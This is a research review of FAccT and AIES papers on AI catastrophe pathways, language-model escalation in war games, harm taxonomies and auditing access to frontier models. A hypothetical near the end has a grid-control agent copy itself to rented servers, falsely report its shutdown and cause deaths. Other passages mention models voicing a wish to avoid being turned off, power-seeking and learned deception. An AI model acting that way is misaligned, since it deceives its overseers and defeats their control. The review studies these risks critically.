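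Some critics would rather focus on the present risks of AI than on extinction. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that the AI Now Institute carries on its website, warns that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also warns that the race already under way to build AI-powered weapons could lead to a catastrophic war without any superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has spent much of his career on existential risk, would not give up the subject, but he and Cave had warned about the dangers of talk of an AI race at AIES five years earlier.

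## Which accepted papers trace a route from AI to catastrophe step by step?

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, AIES 2022) comes closest to tracing whole routes from AI to catastrophe. It connects AI systems that existed in 2022 to nuclear war, pandemics and permanent dictatorship. A search of the two conferences' programmes, though far from complete, found no paper that does the same for a misaligned AI that takes power from people. Most of the accepted papers on racing and misuse examine one step, such as why a developer would skip safety precautions. Other accepted papers cover parts of a route or test a single step by experiment.

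### A map of indirect routes

Benjamin Bucknall wrote the paper as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen runs a laboratory on online information threats at the University of Connecticut. They had submitted an earlier version to the AI safety workshop SafeAI 2022. They thought that people who studied existential risk from AI mostly assumed machines at least as capable as humans, while fairness researchers studied existing systems but rarely asked whether these could threaten humanity's future.

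They connected the two with the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. A risk factor need not be an existential catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival but could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that do.

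Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied this to "near-term" AI, meaning AI that already exists or that developers are building with a clear path to release. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised the label at AIES two years earlier, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen kept it because they thought it was useful if precisely defined.

The paper focuses on power and information. On power, it considers how AI changes relations between rival states, between states and large companies, and between states and their citizens. On information, it considers search engines, social media and cyberattacks. A diagram then connects these effects to the main sources of existential risk, using seven kinds of causal link:

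| Causal link | Where it leads in the diagram |
|---|---|
| AI arms race | From rivalry between states to unsafe general AI, and to neglect of other risks |
| Great-power war | From rivalry between states to nuclear and biological weapons |
| Malicious use | From AI to engineered pathogens, and to disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions | From training AI to climate change |
| Surveillance | From state power over citizens to a permanent repressive regime |
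| Lobbying and regulation | From relations between states and companies to worse political decisions |
| Changes in collective behaviour | From social media to worse political decisions, pandemics and climate change |

The route from social media to a pandemic shows how the evidence thins out along the way. It has five links:

1. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and they optimise it to hold people's attention because they earn money from advertising. This is well documented.
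2. The AI promotes material that makes people angry or confirms what they already believe, so false claims spread further. The paper cites research that supports this, but researchers still dispute how much of the effect comes from the algorithms.
3. People who believe false claims about a disease refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, often on social media. The paper gives no estimate of how many people behaved differently as a result.
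4. The disease kills many more people than it otherwise would. This is plausible, since quarantine and vaccination depend on public cooperation, but its size depends on the previous link.
5. A future pandemic is so dangerous that the failed response leads to extinction or permanent collapse. This is conjecture, and COVID-19 came nowhere near it.

The lessons of COVID-19 may stop applying at the last step. A disease that killed half the people it infected would frighten many who ignored a milder one, so misinformation might have less effect in the pandemics where it could do the most harm.

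An example with invented numbers shows what it would mean to call AI a risk factor here. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic so severe that civilisation survives only if the public cooperates. If AI-driven misinformation raises the chance that cooperation fails from 20% to 30%, it adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, or one chance in a thousand. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Nick Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is extremely valuable, and by that standard one in a thousand is a lot. A sceptic could reply that all three inputs are guesses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include no such numbers in their paper because they thought that adding them, though potentially useful, would be challenging and speculative.

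Other routes also start with solid evidence and end in speculation. On surveillance, the paper cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster than experts had realised, in democracies as well as autocracies. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. But the paper doesn't explain how such cameras, or much better tools, would let a government rule the world permanently. On climate change, the paper cites an estimate that the technology industry produced 3% to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. AI accounted for only part of that, so its direct contribution to a climate catastrophe would be small.

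The abstract's claim that the routes "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities" is true of those through social media and surveillance. It is less true of the route to engineered pathogens, which the authors admit is speculative, and it can't be true of the route to unsafe general AI. An arms race in 2022 could teach developers bad habits, but that route still requires someone to build general AI.

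Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also suggested, very tentatively, that the diagram could help researchers decide what to study. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of risk, whereas surveillance affects only one, so rivalry might deserve more attention. Counting arrows is a poor guide, though, because one strong route to permanent dictatorship could matter more than five weak routes to other disasters. They also set aside the ways AI might reduce risk, for example by helping scientists design vaccines, so the paper can't show whether AI makes existential catastrophe more likely overall.

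A footnote thanks an anonymous AIES or workshop reviewer for observing that cybersecurity might affect other parts of the diagram, such as relations between states and their citizens. The authors replied that these effects weren't large enough to include.

### From delegation to loss of control

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (FAccT 2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues looked further ahead, at systems that can act with less human direction. They presented the subject as a continuation of fairness research on anticipating harm.

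The paper doesn't draw a line between systems that are agents and systems that aren't. Instead, it lists four characteristics that make a system more "agentic", especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a measurable objective.
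- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

Someone who reviews research with a search engine has to choose the search terms, pick the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent because it stays within the factory and affects only the product it makes.

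Many ethics researchers dislike calling software an agent because the term can hide who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues agreed that people remain responsible, just as an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes. But they thought denying machines any agency was also dangerous, because people might then fail to notice when they were giving up their own.

In one route the paper describes, many small decisions add up to widespread harm. A single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, even though no individual recommendation would have looked alarming. Systems that plan ahead pose another problem. A video site's algorithm that learns to maximise viewing over months has an incentive to change what its users like, because that may work better than serving their existing tastes.

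The route to loss of control is also gradual:

1. Companies and armed forces adopt more agentic systems because these are cheaper or more effective than people, or because their rivals have them.
2. Each organisation hands over a few more decisions. None sees a large enough risk to stop, even if the combined risk is large.
3. The systems become hard to control, because designers struggle to write down the right objective, and a system trained on the right one may still behave differently in new conditions.
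4. People can no longer understand why the systems make the long series of decisions that they do.
5. A community loses the ability to decide together how to govern itself.

The first step already had examples in 2023. Google used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, to control cooling in its data centres, and Amazon applied it to its supply chains. Laboratory experiments supported the third step. The second and fifth rest mainly on argument, and Chan and colleagues stressed that people choose to hand over power and that this is not inevitable. In this account, people could lose control if nobody oversaw the systems as a whole, even if each system did roughly what its owner wanted.

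The paper also briefly describes a more direct danger. A system might seek money and influence without anyone asking it to, because they are useful for almost any goal. As early evidence, Chan and colleagues cited a 2022 study which found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to say it wanted to gain wealth or to persuade its operator not to turn it off. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can express a goal without pursuing it.

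Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen name the catastrophes their routes lead to but pass quickly over some of the mechanisms. Chan and colleagues explain the mechanisms in more detail, but they don't argue that people would lose power permanently or that anyone would die. They also weaken the second link in the pandemic route above by noting evidence on both sides for many of the harms that people attribute to social media.

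Their forecast that developers would build and release more agentic systems has proved right. One of their newest examples was AutoGPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to work through a task. By 2026, software agents were common enough to study in use, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites the FAccT paper, examines how developers supervise them.

### Do language models escalate wars?

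Several routes in the AIES diagram pass through conflict between states, and two experiments tested one way AI could make such conflict worse. In 2023 the US Department of Defense tried out five language models for military planning. If commanders come to rely on such models, any tendency the models have to escalate could worsen a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (FAccT 2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries, some of which wanted to change the world order while others wanted to preserve it. In each run, the same model controlled all eight. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list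 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described what happened.

The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting scenarios (a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 runs in all. They scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. These scores add up, so a country that postured once and attacked once in a day would score 32. The table gives the averages for the calm scenario, with attacks counted across all eight countries in a run.

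| Model | Escalation score | Violent attacks (non-nuclear) | Nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario. GPT-3.5 was much more aggressive, and its average score in the calm scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the two weeks. (The paper calls this a 256% increase, but it is 156%.) Every model built up its military capacity. None showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate, but most of the increases in score over the runs weren't statistically significant either. Rivera and colleagues also worried about sudden jumps, because a model that is usually restrained but occasionally launches missiles is hard to plan around.

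GPT-4-Base is the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that this training matters a great deal, and Rivera and colleagues pointed out that users can often undo it. But a base model is worse at understanding prompts, and this one received a shorter history of past events, so some of its launches may have come from misreading the prompt rather than a tendency to escalate.

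No people played this game, so it can't show whether models are more dangerous than human leaders. The designers also gave the countries conflicting goals and listed nuclear attack as an option. They described the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledged that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an AIES paper, compares language models with human experts, which the earlier experiment did not do. Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both experiments. In the new one, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the US president. The crisis is set in 2026, when an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired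 and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to decide what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with one model writing the discussion for a whole team of six. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed some real differences.

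The remaining differences didn't all point towards war. Every model was more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. On the other hand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were keener to let the AI weapon choose targets. When the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 became more willing to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. (The first was to protect American lives.)

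Of the expert teams that de-escalated in their first move, 65% were aggressive in their second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. This suggests the models were less consistent in their caution, but the margin of error for the experts' figure runs from 50% to 78%, so the true gap could be small.

The results also depended on how the researchers used the models. When asked directly for a team's decision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. When the models first wrote out a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. The discussions were unrealistic because the imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did, which is a serious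 flaw in a tool meant to predict how different people would behave.

The experiments show that some language models escalated conflicts in simulation, but not that models generally escalate more than people do. Neither experiment compared models with people in a crisis that could spiral as each side responded to the other. Rivera and colleagues let countries react to each other but had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues had human players, but the situation in the second move didn't depend on what a team did in the first. Both experiments also assume that a government has given a model real influence, which is a separate step and perhaps the one that policy can most easily prevent.

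Both experiments also used old models. The first used models from 2023, and the second used nothing newer than GPT-4o, from 2024. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already behaved so differently, the results are a weak guide to the models of late 2026. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites both experiments and is about keeping escalation under control. According to dblp, Emelia Probasco and colleagues presented a paper at AIES 2024 on the safety of AI systems that support military decisions.

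### The missing takeover scenario

A step-by-step account of an AI takeover would have to explain how developers end up with a system whose goals differ from theirs, why they don't notice, how it gains resources or influence, and why people then fail to stop it. Accepted papers cover parts of this account. Carey showed in an AIES paper how a programming error could make a robot ignore an order to shut down, and Chan and colleagues explained why a system might seek power whatever its goal. The last step is the hardest to explain, because the system would have to defeat everyone else as well as resist its operators.

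Fuller accounts exist outside the two conferences. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite two works on AI that seeks power: Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano's 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen chose to focus instead on indirect routes to catastrophe from less capable AI.

Judging by the titles, no paper on FAccT's 2025 list describes a takeover scenario. The closest to a pathway analysis is "The Reality of AI and Biorisk". Two other papers on the list are about possible remedies for rivalry between states. One, with Bucknall as first author, covers areas of technical AI safety in which rival countries could cooperate. The other, by S. Siddiqui and colleagues, covers topics for talks between the United States and China.

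Most of the titles in the 2024 lists from FAccT and dblp don't suggest a takeover scenario either, though the check did not reach the end of either list. A title search can also miss a scenario inside a paper on another subject. The search did not cover AIES 2025, AIES 2026 or FAccT 2026, which received a record 985 full submissions. So there may well be an accepted paper that sets out a takeover step by step. If there isn't, that wouldn't show that reviewers reject such papers, because researchers may never have submitted one.

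## How do the conferences' harm taxonomies treat catastrophe and loss of control?

Harm taxonomies sort the ways AI can hurt people into named categories so that others can look for each one. The main taxonomies at FAccT and AIES have categories for misuse and for damage to society, which would cover parts of a catastrophe. None has a main category for people losing control of an AI system, so an account of an AI takeover would be hard to classify.

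### How a taxonomy is built

Researchers who build a taxonomy first decide which systems and kinds of harm to cover. They then collect examples from workshops, published research or news reports, label each kind of harm, and merge similar labels into categories. They can stop when new examples fit the existing labels. The choice of scope matters most, because the final categories can't include anything the researchers ruled out at the start.

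Other people then use the finished categories to guide their work. An auditor may test a chatbot for each harm on the list, a funder may pay for new tests where few exist, and a scholar counting papers may use the categories to sort them by topic. A harm without a category is easy to miss because nobody has to decide to leave it out.

### Risks from language models

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), published at FAccT, is probably the most influential of the conference taxonomies. Its 23 authors all worked at DeepMind and included Geoffrey Irving, known for alignment research, and Abeba Birhane, known for ethics research.

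The researchers began with workshops in which DeepMind staff from several disciplines tried to foresee what could go wrong. They then searched research in fields from gender studies to machine-learning safety, as well as policy papers and news articles, for risks they had missed. They didn't say how many sources they reviewed, but their reference list has more than 200 entries. They identified 21 risks in six areas. They called a risk "observed" if language models had already shown it, and "anticipated" if they hadn't but the researchers thought it likely enough to deserve attention. About half were anticipated.

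| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes, offensive language, norms that exclude people, worse performance for some groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaks of private data | Correct guesses about sensitive facts |
| Misinformation harms | False information, including bad medical or legal advice | None |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation | Malware, fraud, surveillance and censorship |
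| Human-computer interaction harms | Assistants that reinforce gender or ethnic stereotypes | Too much trust in chatbots, loss of privacy, manipulation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Use of energy, water and materials | Inequality and worse jobs, lost income for artists, unequal access |

Extreme misuse would belong under malicious uses. The examples there don't include biological or chemical weapons, though Weidinger and colleagues said other misuses were possible. An analysis of a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would start from the entry on surveillance, which mentions the threat to democratic values but not how long it might last.

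The nearest thing to loss of control is in the area on human-computer interaction, which includes the risk that chatbots might learn to exploit people's mental biases, or even deceive them, to reach a goal. Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment in which two AI agents negotiating with each other learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. But this entry is about chatbots manipulating their users rather than operators being unable to switch a system off.

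The omission was deliberate. Weidinger and colleagues covered only the language models of the time and referred readers elsewhere, including to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for the safety of more advanced AI. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but it becomes a problem if people treat the six areas as a full list of what can go wrong, which is easy to do because they call the taxonomy "comprehensive".

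### Harms to people and groups

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which AIES published in 2023, covers algorithms of every kind. Most of its authors worked at Google. They searched a database of computing research, which gave them 85 articles, and found 125 more sources by following citations and searching the publications of other organisations. After removing 38 that were unsuitable or unavailable in full, they had 172. They sorted the harms in these sources into five types:

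- Representational harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly showed Black women.
- Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or money, as when a system wrongly denies someone welfare benefits.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, such as speech recognition that makes more errors with Black speakers.
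- Interpersonal harms include violence and harassment, damage to health, loss of privacy, and "loss of agency or control".
- Societal harms affect information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment.

The phrase "loss of agency or control" refers to people's control over their own lives. In one example, a photo app showed a person at work a picture of their dead mother, and they struggled to concentrate afterwards. The entry also covers profiling that people can't contest, but it doesn't concern shutting down an AI system.

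Systemic collapse fits the taxonomy better, because the societal type includes weapons of war, damage to systems of government and "flash crashes" in financial markets. But the taxonomy has no scale of severity. A market crash that lasts ten minutes would go in the same category as one that destroys an economy, and the category for damage to health covers both a single car accident and a pandemic.

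The search terms help explain the result. Shelby and colleagues searched for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", but not "existential risk" or "AI safety". Following citations took them slightly beyond the fairness literature. For example, they cited an article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on connecting near-term and long-term concerns about AI, but as a source on financial loss and unemployment.

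### What later research inherited

Other researchers have built on these two papers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier taxonomies, started from the six areas in the FAccT paper, partly because they were widely cited. Those areas didn't cover everything in the wider literature, so the final version has a seventh for the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. Silva and Oduro cited both conference taxonomies to define "AI ethics" when they counted papers, and put loss of control under "AI safety".

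In their AIES paper *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 to find out which risks researchers had tests for. They used a similar set of six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Malicious use explicitly includes weapons, and "information and safety" covers hazardous information, so extreme misuse fits into this taxonomy more easily than into the 2022 one.

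Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations on representation and toxicity, but few on malicious use, human autonomy or socioeconomic harm, where most routes to catastrophe would fall. Only four of all the evaluations covered AI-generated audio, and none covered video. These figures are now three years old, and governments and AI companies have since developed many more tests for dangerous misuse.

Most evaluations also assessed a model in isolation. In an earlier version of the review, which Google DeepMind (2023) summarised, 85.6% of evaluations measured what a model could do, 9.1% how people interacted with it and 5.3% its effects on society. This matters because loss of control also depends on what a system has access to and whether its operators are paying attention.

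Including a harm in a taxonomy doesn't guarantee a good test for it. In 2018 researchers released two sets of sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, to check for gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. AI developers then adopted them as general tests of bias in language models, and designers of tests for image models copied the approach. Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured links between gender and occupation, while religion, disability and age got much less attention. Testing for loss of control could become similarly narrow if developers settled on a simple test, such as asking a model whether it minds being switched off.

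General categories can also be too vague to use. In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argued at AIES that communities should rework them to suit their own values. The term "vernacularize" comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities adapt human rights to local life. Kennedy and Vargas Campos found seven types of risk that general taxonomies tend to share. Six are those of Weidinger and colleagues, and the seventh is harm to human systems and institutions.

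Kennedy and Vargas Campos use the example of misinformation in schools, which they renamed "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms". A wrong answer from an AI tutor misleads a student, but it can also damage trust between students and teachers, and teachers may get the blame. They wrote that such harms "may even be catastrophic" in education, evidently meaning serious damage to education, not harm on the scale of a pandemic.

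The method works best for harms that differ from place to place. Human extinction would be the same everywhere, and no school or hospital would think of it as a problem for its own sector. But local knowledge could be very useful for the earlier steps toward catastrophe. For example, engineers at a power company know which equipment they could still run by hand if they lost control of their software.

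### One scenario under five taxonomies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, groups risks by how they arise: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is classed as a malfunction, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks, such as the loss of many jobs at once, come from the widespread use of AI.

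The choice of categories matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to run its grid, and its engineers decide to replace the agent with a newer one. The agent's goal is to keep the grid stable, and it predicts that the newer system would do worse. It copies itself to rented servers, tells the engineers that the shutdown worked, and keeps running the grid. Agents at other companies, built on the same model, do the same. The engineers eventually find out, but every attempt to remove the agents causes blackouts, and people die.

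| Taxonomy | Closest category | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human-computer interaction harms | The agent deceived the engineers | The agent avoided shutdown |
| Shelby and colleagues | Societal harms and damage to health | Blackouts and deaths, and which groups suffered most | Why nobody could stop the agent |
| Kennedy and Vargas Campos | Harm to human systems and institutions | What the failure meant for the people who run the grid | That the same failure happened at many companies |
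| Rauh and colleagues | Human autonomy and integrity harms | People lost the power to decide | How the agent took that power |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | The loss of control itself | Which groups suffered most |

The taxonomies differ partly because some sort harms by effect and others by cause. Shelby and colleagues mostly sorted by effect. Under that method, losing control of an AI system would be one way that blackouts and deaths come about, not a separate harm, so their taxonomy reasonably has no category for it. That reason doesn't apply to Weidinger and colleagues or to Rauh and colleagues. Both have a category for malicious use, which is also a cause, so they could have added one for loss of control without changing their method.

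Sorting by cause has a drawback too, because the category doesn't show who was harmed. If the blackouts mainly killed people in poor districts who had no generators, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would still class the event as a malfunction. An investigator would need something like the AIES taxonomy to ask why those people had less protection.

### Must a harm have happened already?

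In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, presented at AIES, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) argued for concentrating on harm that has already occurred, contrasting "existing" risks with existential ones. They considered some research on existential risk essential for long-term planning, but thought that protecting people today requires knowing how AI harms them now. They also thought that existing harms could build up into more severe ones. They complained that many earlier taxonomies were based on little real-world evidence and didn't identify who was affected.

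Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from 499 incidents in two public databases. They found 41 kinds of harm in 12 categories, and 14 kinds of failure that led to them. Malicious use played a part in 198 incidents, or about 40%. Impersonation and identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 cases. Most incidents hurt people who weren't using the AI system. Nine incidents involved physical harm, and someone died in five of them. People at a workshop could have guessed that deepfakes would be a problem, but not how common they would be compared with other harms. These figures are useful to a regulator with a limited budget, even though the databases over-represent incidents that attract press coverage.

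Requiring evidence also keeps a taxonomy short enough to be useful, since people can imagine any number of disasters. Weidinger and colleagues could offer evidence and remedies for the risks they had observed, but had much less to say about the others.

The drawback is that harms with no precedent are left out. Li and colleagues prepared some labels that fit no incident, and they left these out of the published taxonomy. The power grid case would therefore be missing until it happened. The databases could include a small loss of control, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop, but if the loss were permanent, it would be too late to learn from it. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they would probably miss the gradual handover of decisions that Chan and colleagues described at FAccT in 2023.

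A record of past harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one kind of AI failure kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of killing a million. The rare failure would kill 10,000 people a year on average, a hundred times as many as the common one. Yet there is about a 90% chance that a ten-year record would contain no example of it. This argument depends on the 1% figure, however, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability for loss of control. A made-up probability could justify ranking almost any risk first.

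Experience since 2022 gives some support to listing harms before they happen. Weidinger and colleagues listed fraud, cyberattacks and lost income for artists as anticipated risks. Three years later, Li and colleagues studied incidents that included many deepfake scams, 11 cyberattacks, and 69 cases in which people lost rights over their work or likeness. The match is loose, because many of the scams used fake voices or video, not language models. But if Weidinger and colleagues had listed only observed harms, they would have left out several problems that soon became common.

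Their paper also shows that FAccT reviewers accepted risks that had not yet been observed. Weidinger and colleagues included an anticipated risk if it seemed likely enough, which they judged mainly from experience with other language technologies. This approach favours new versions of familiar problems. People committed fraud long before language models existed, so it was easy to see how a chatbot might help them, but nobody has ever permanently lost control to a machine. The evidence for that risk is different, such as Carey's proof about faulty robots and shutdown orders. It is enough to list the risk as "anticipated", but not to estimate how likely the disaster is.

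Shelby and colleagues warned that a taxonomy can draw attention away from harms that aren't in it, and asked the people who use theirs to keep imagining new harms. This is good advice, but an auditor with a deadline will probably consider only the listed categories.

A more dependable solution is to record more about each harm. Li and colleagues mention a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that considers how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. They also cite a 2023 taxonomy by Hoffman and Frase that separates harms that have happened from those that haven't. With these additions, the AIES taxonomies could distinguish a brief blackout from the permanent collapse of a society, and could include the collapse without implying it had occurred.

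The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that interacting AI agents might collude, or all fail in the same way at once, but that there is still little evidence of either.

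## What have the conferences published on auditing and access to frontier models since 2023?

In 2024, FAccT and AIES published at least six papers on how people outside an AI company can find out what its most advanced models do. They cover auditors' access to models, records of what AI agents do, reports to governments, the choice of auditor, approval before release, and red-teaming. Carson Ezell and Noam Kolt each co-wrote three of the six.

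An AI audit is a structured test of whether a system, or the company behind it, meets some standard. People worried about discrimination and people worried about nerve agents both need a way to check a company's claims, but the company usually decides what outsiders may see.

### From bias to dangerous capabilities

Auditing research at these conferences began with bias. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades" at the first FAT* in 2018. They found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in "Actionable Auditing", at AIES, that the companies named in the first audit had narrowed the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also covers loss of control, cites "Actionable Auditing" and "Outsider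 Oversight", an AIES 2022 paper on how to organise third-party audits.

New York City law requires bias audits for automated hiring tools. A study of this auditing system by Lara Groves and colleagues won a best-paper award at FAccT in 2024.

A bias audit usually measures an average, while an audit for dangerous capabilities looks for the worst thing a model can do. If a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 50% of women, an auditor who submits 100 applications from each group will typically misjudge the 10-point gap by about 7 points. With 10,000 from each group, the typical error falls to 0.7 points, so the auditor can measure the gap accurately by submitting more queries.

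If one prompt in a million gets a chatbot to give usable instructions for a weapon, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of finding one. A determined attacker will search for such prompts, so the auditor needs a way to search for them too.

### What can an auditor see?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a FAccT paper, argued that auditors can't search well enough if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. They distinguished several kinds of access:

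| Access | What the auditor gets | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's inputs | That a failure exists, if the auditor finds an input that causes it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible word was | The same, with a better-guided search |
| White-box | The whole model, including the right to train it further | Which hidden abilities it has, what causes a failure and, to some extent, whether a failure is absent |
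| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Where a problem came from and how the company dealt with it |

White-box access helps auditors search for failures because they can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the model's answer, then keep adjusting the prompt until the model fails. Attackers already benefit from this indirectly. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed a prompt on an openly available model and then tried it on the closed models.

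Auditors with white-box access can also retrain the model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often hides an ability without removing it, and retraining on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. An auditor who does this learns what someone who stole the model could do with it.

The third advantage of white-box access is that it can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can ask questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but some untested question might still reveal a difference. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two users. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for flattering them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods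 for reading internal activity are still unreliable, so auditors can't yet depend on this test, but its potential is a reason to develop those methods.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors in a different way, by giving them information such as a model's training data and what the company has already tested. Auditors of public training datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that the people who built the datasets had missed. Auditors who know what a company has already tested can also use their limited time to test other things.

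Companies object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues replied that a company could let auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or bring them into a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who number about 300, visit nuclear sites. They added that contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors to secrecy, and that AI companies routinely hire each other's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

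As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been essentially black-box, meaning that auditors could query the models but not inspect their inner workings. Casper and colleagues worried that this would become the norm, and that weak audits would lead regulators to trust systems they shouldn't. Their argument also applies to privacy, copyright and discrimination, but it is strongest for rare and severe failures, because a few ordinary queries are least likely to reveal them.

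An EAAMO paper from the same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argued that auditors need at least black-box access, which works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because black-box access may be necessary but not enough. Cen and Alur left open when an auditor needs more.

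Cen returned to that question two years later. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the audited model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. The third was a stand-in for computing power. The auditors had three tasks:

- Fairness: estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and computing power mattered more than access.
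- Manipulation: tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or had substituted its answer to a different input. Access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, was decisive.
- Lies: tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, but seeing more added much less. For kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't met in training, more access didn't always help.

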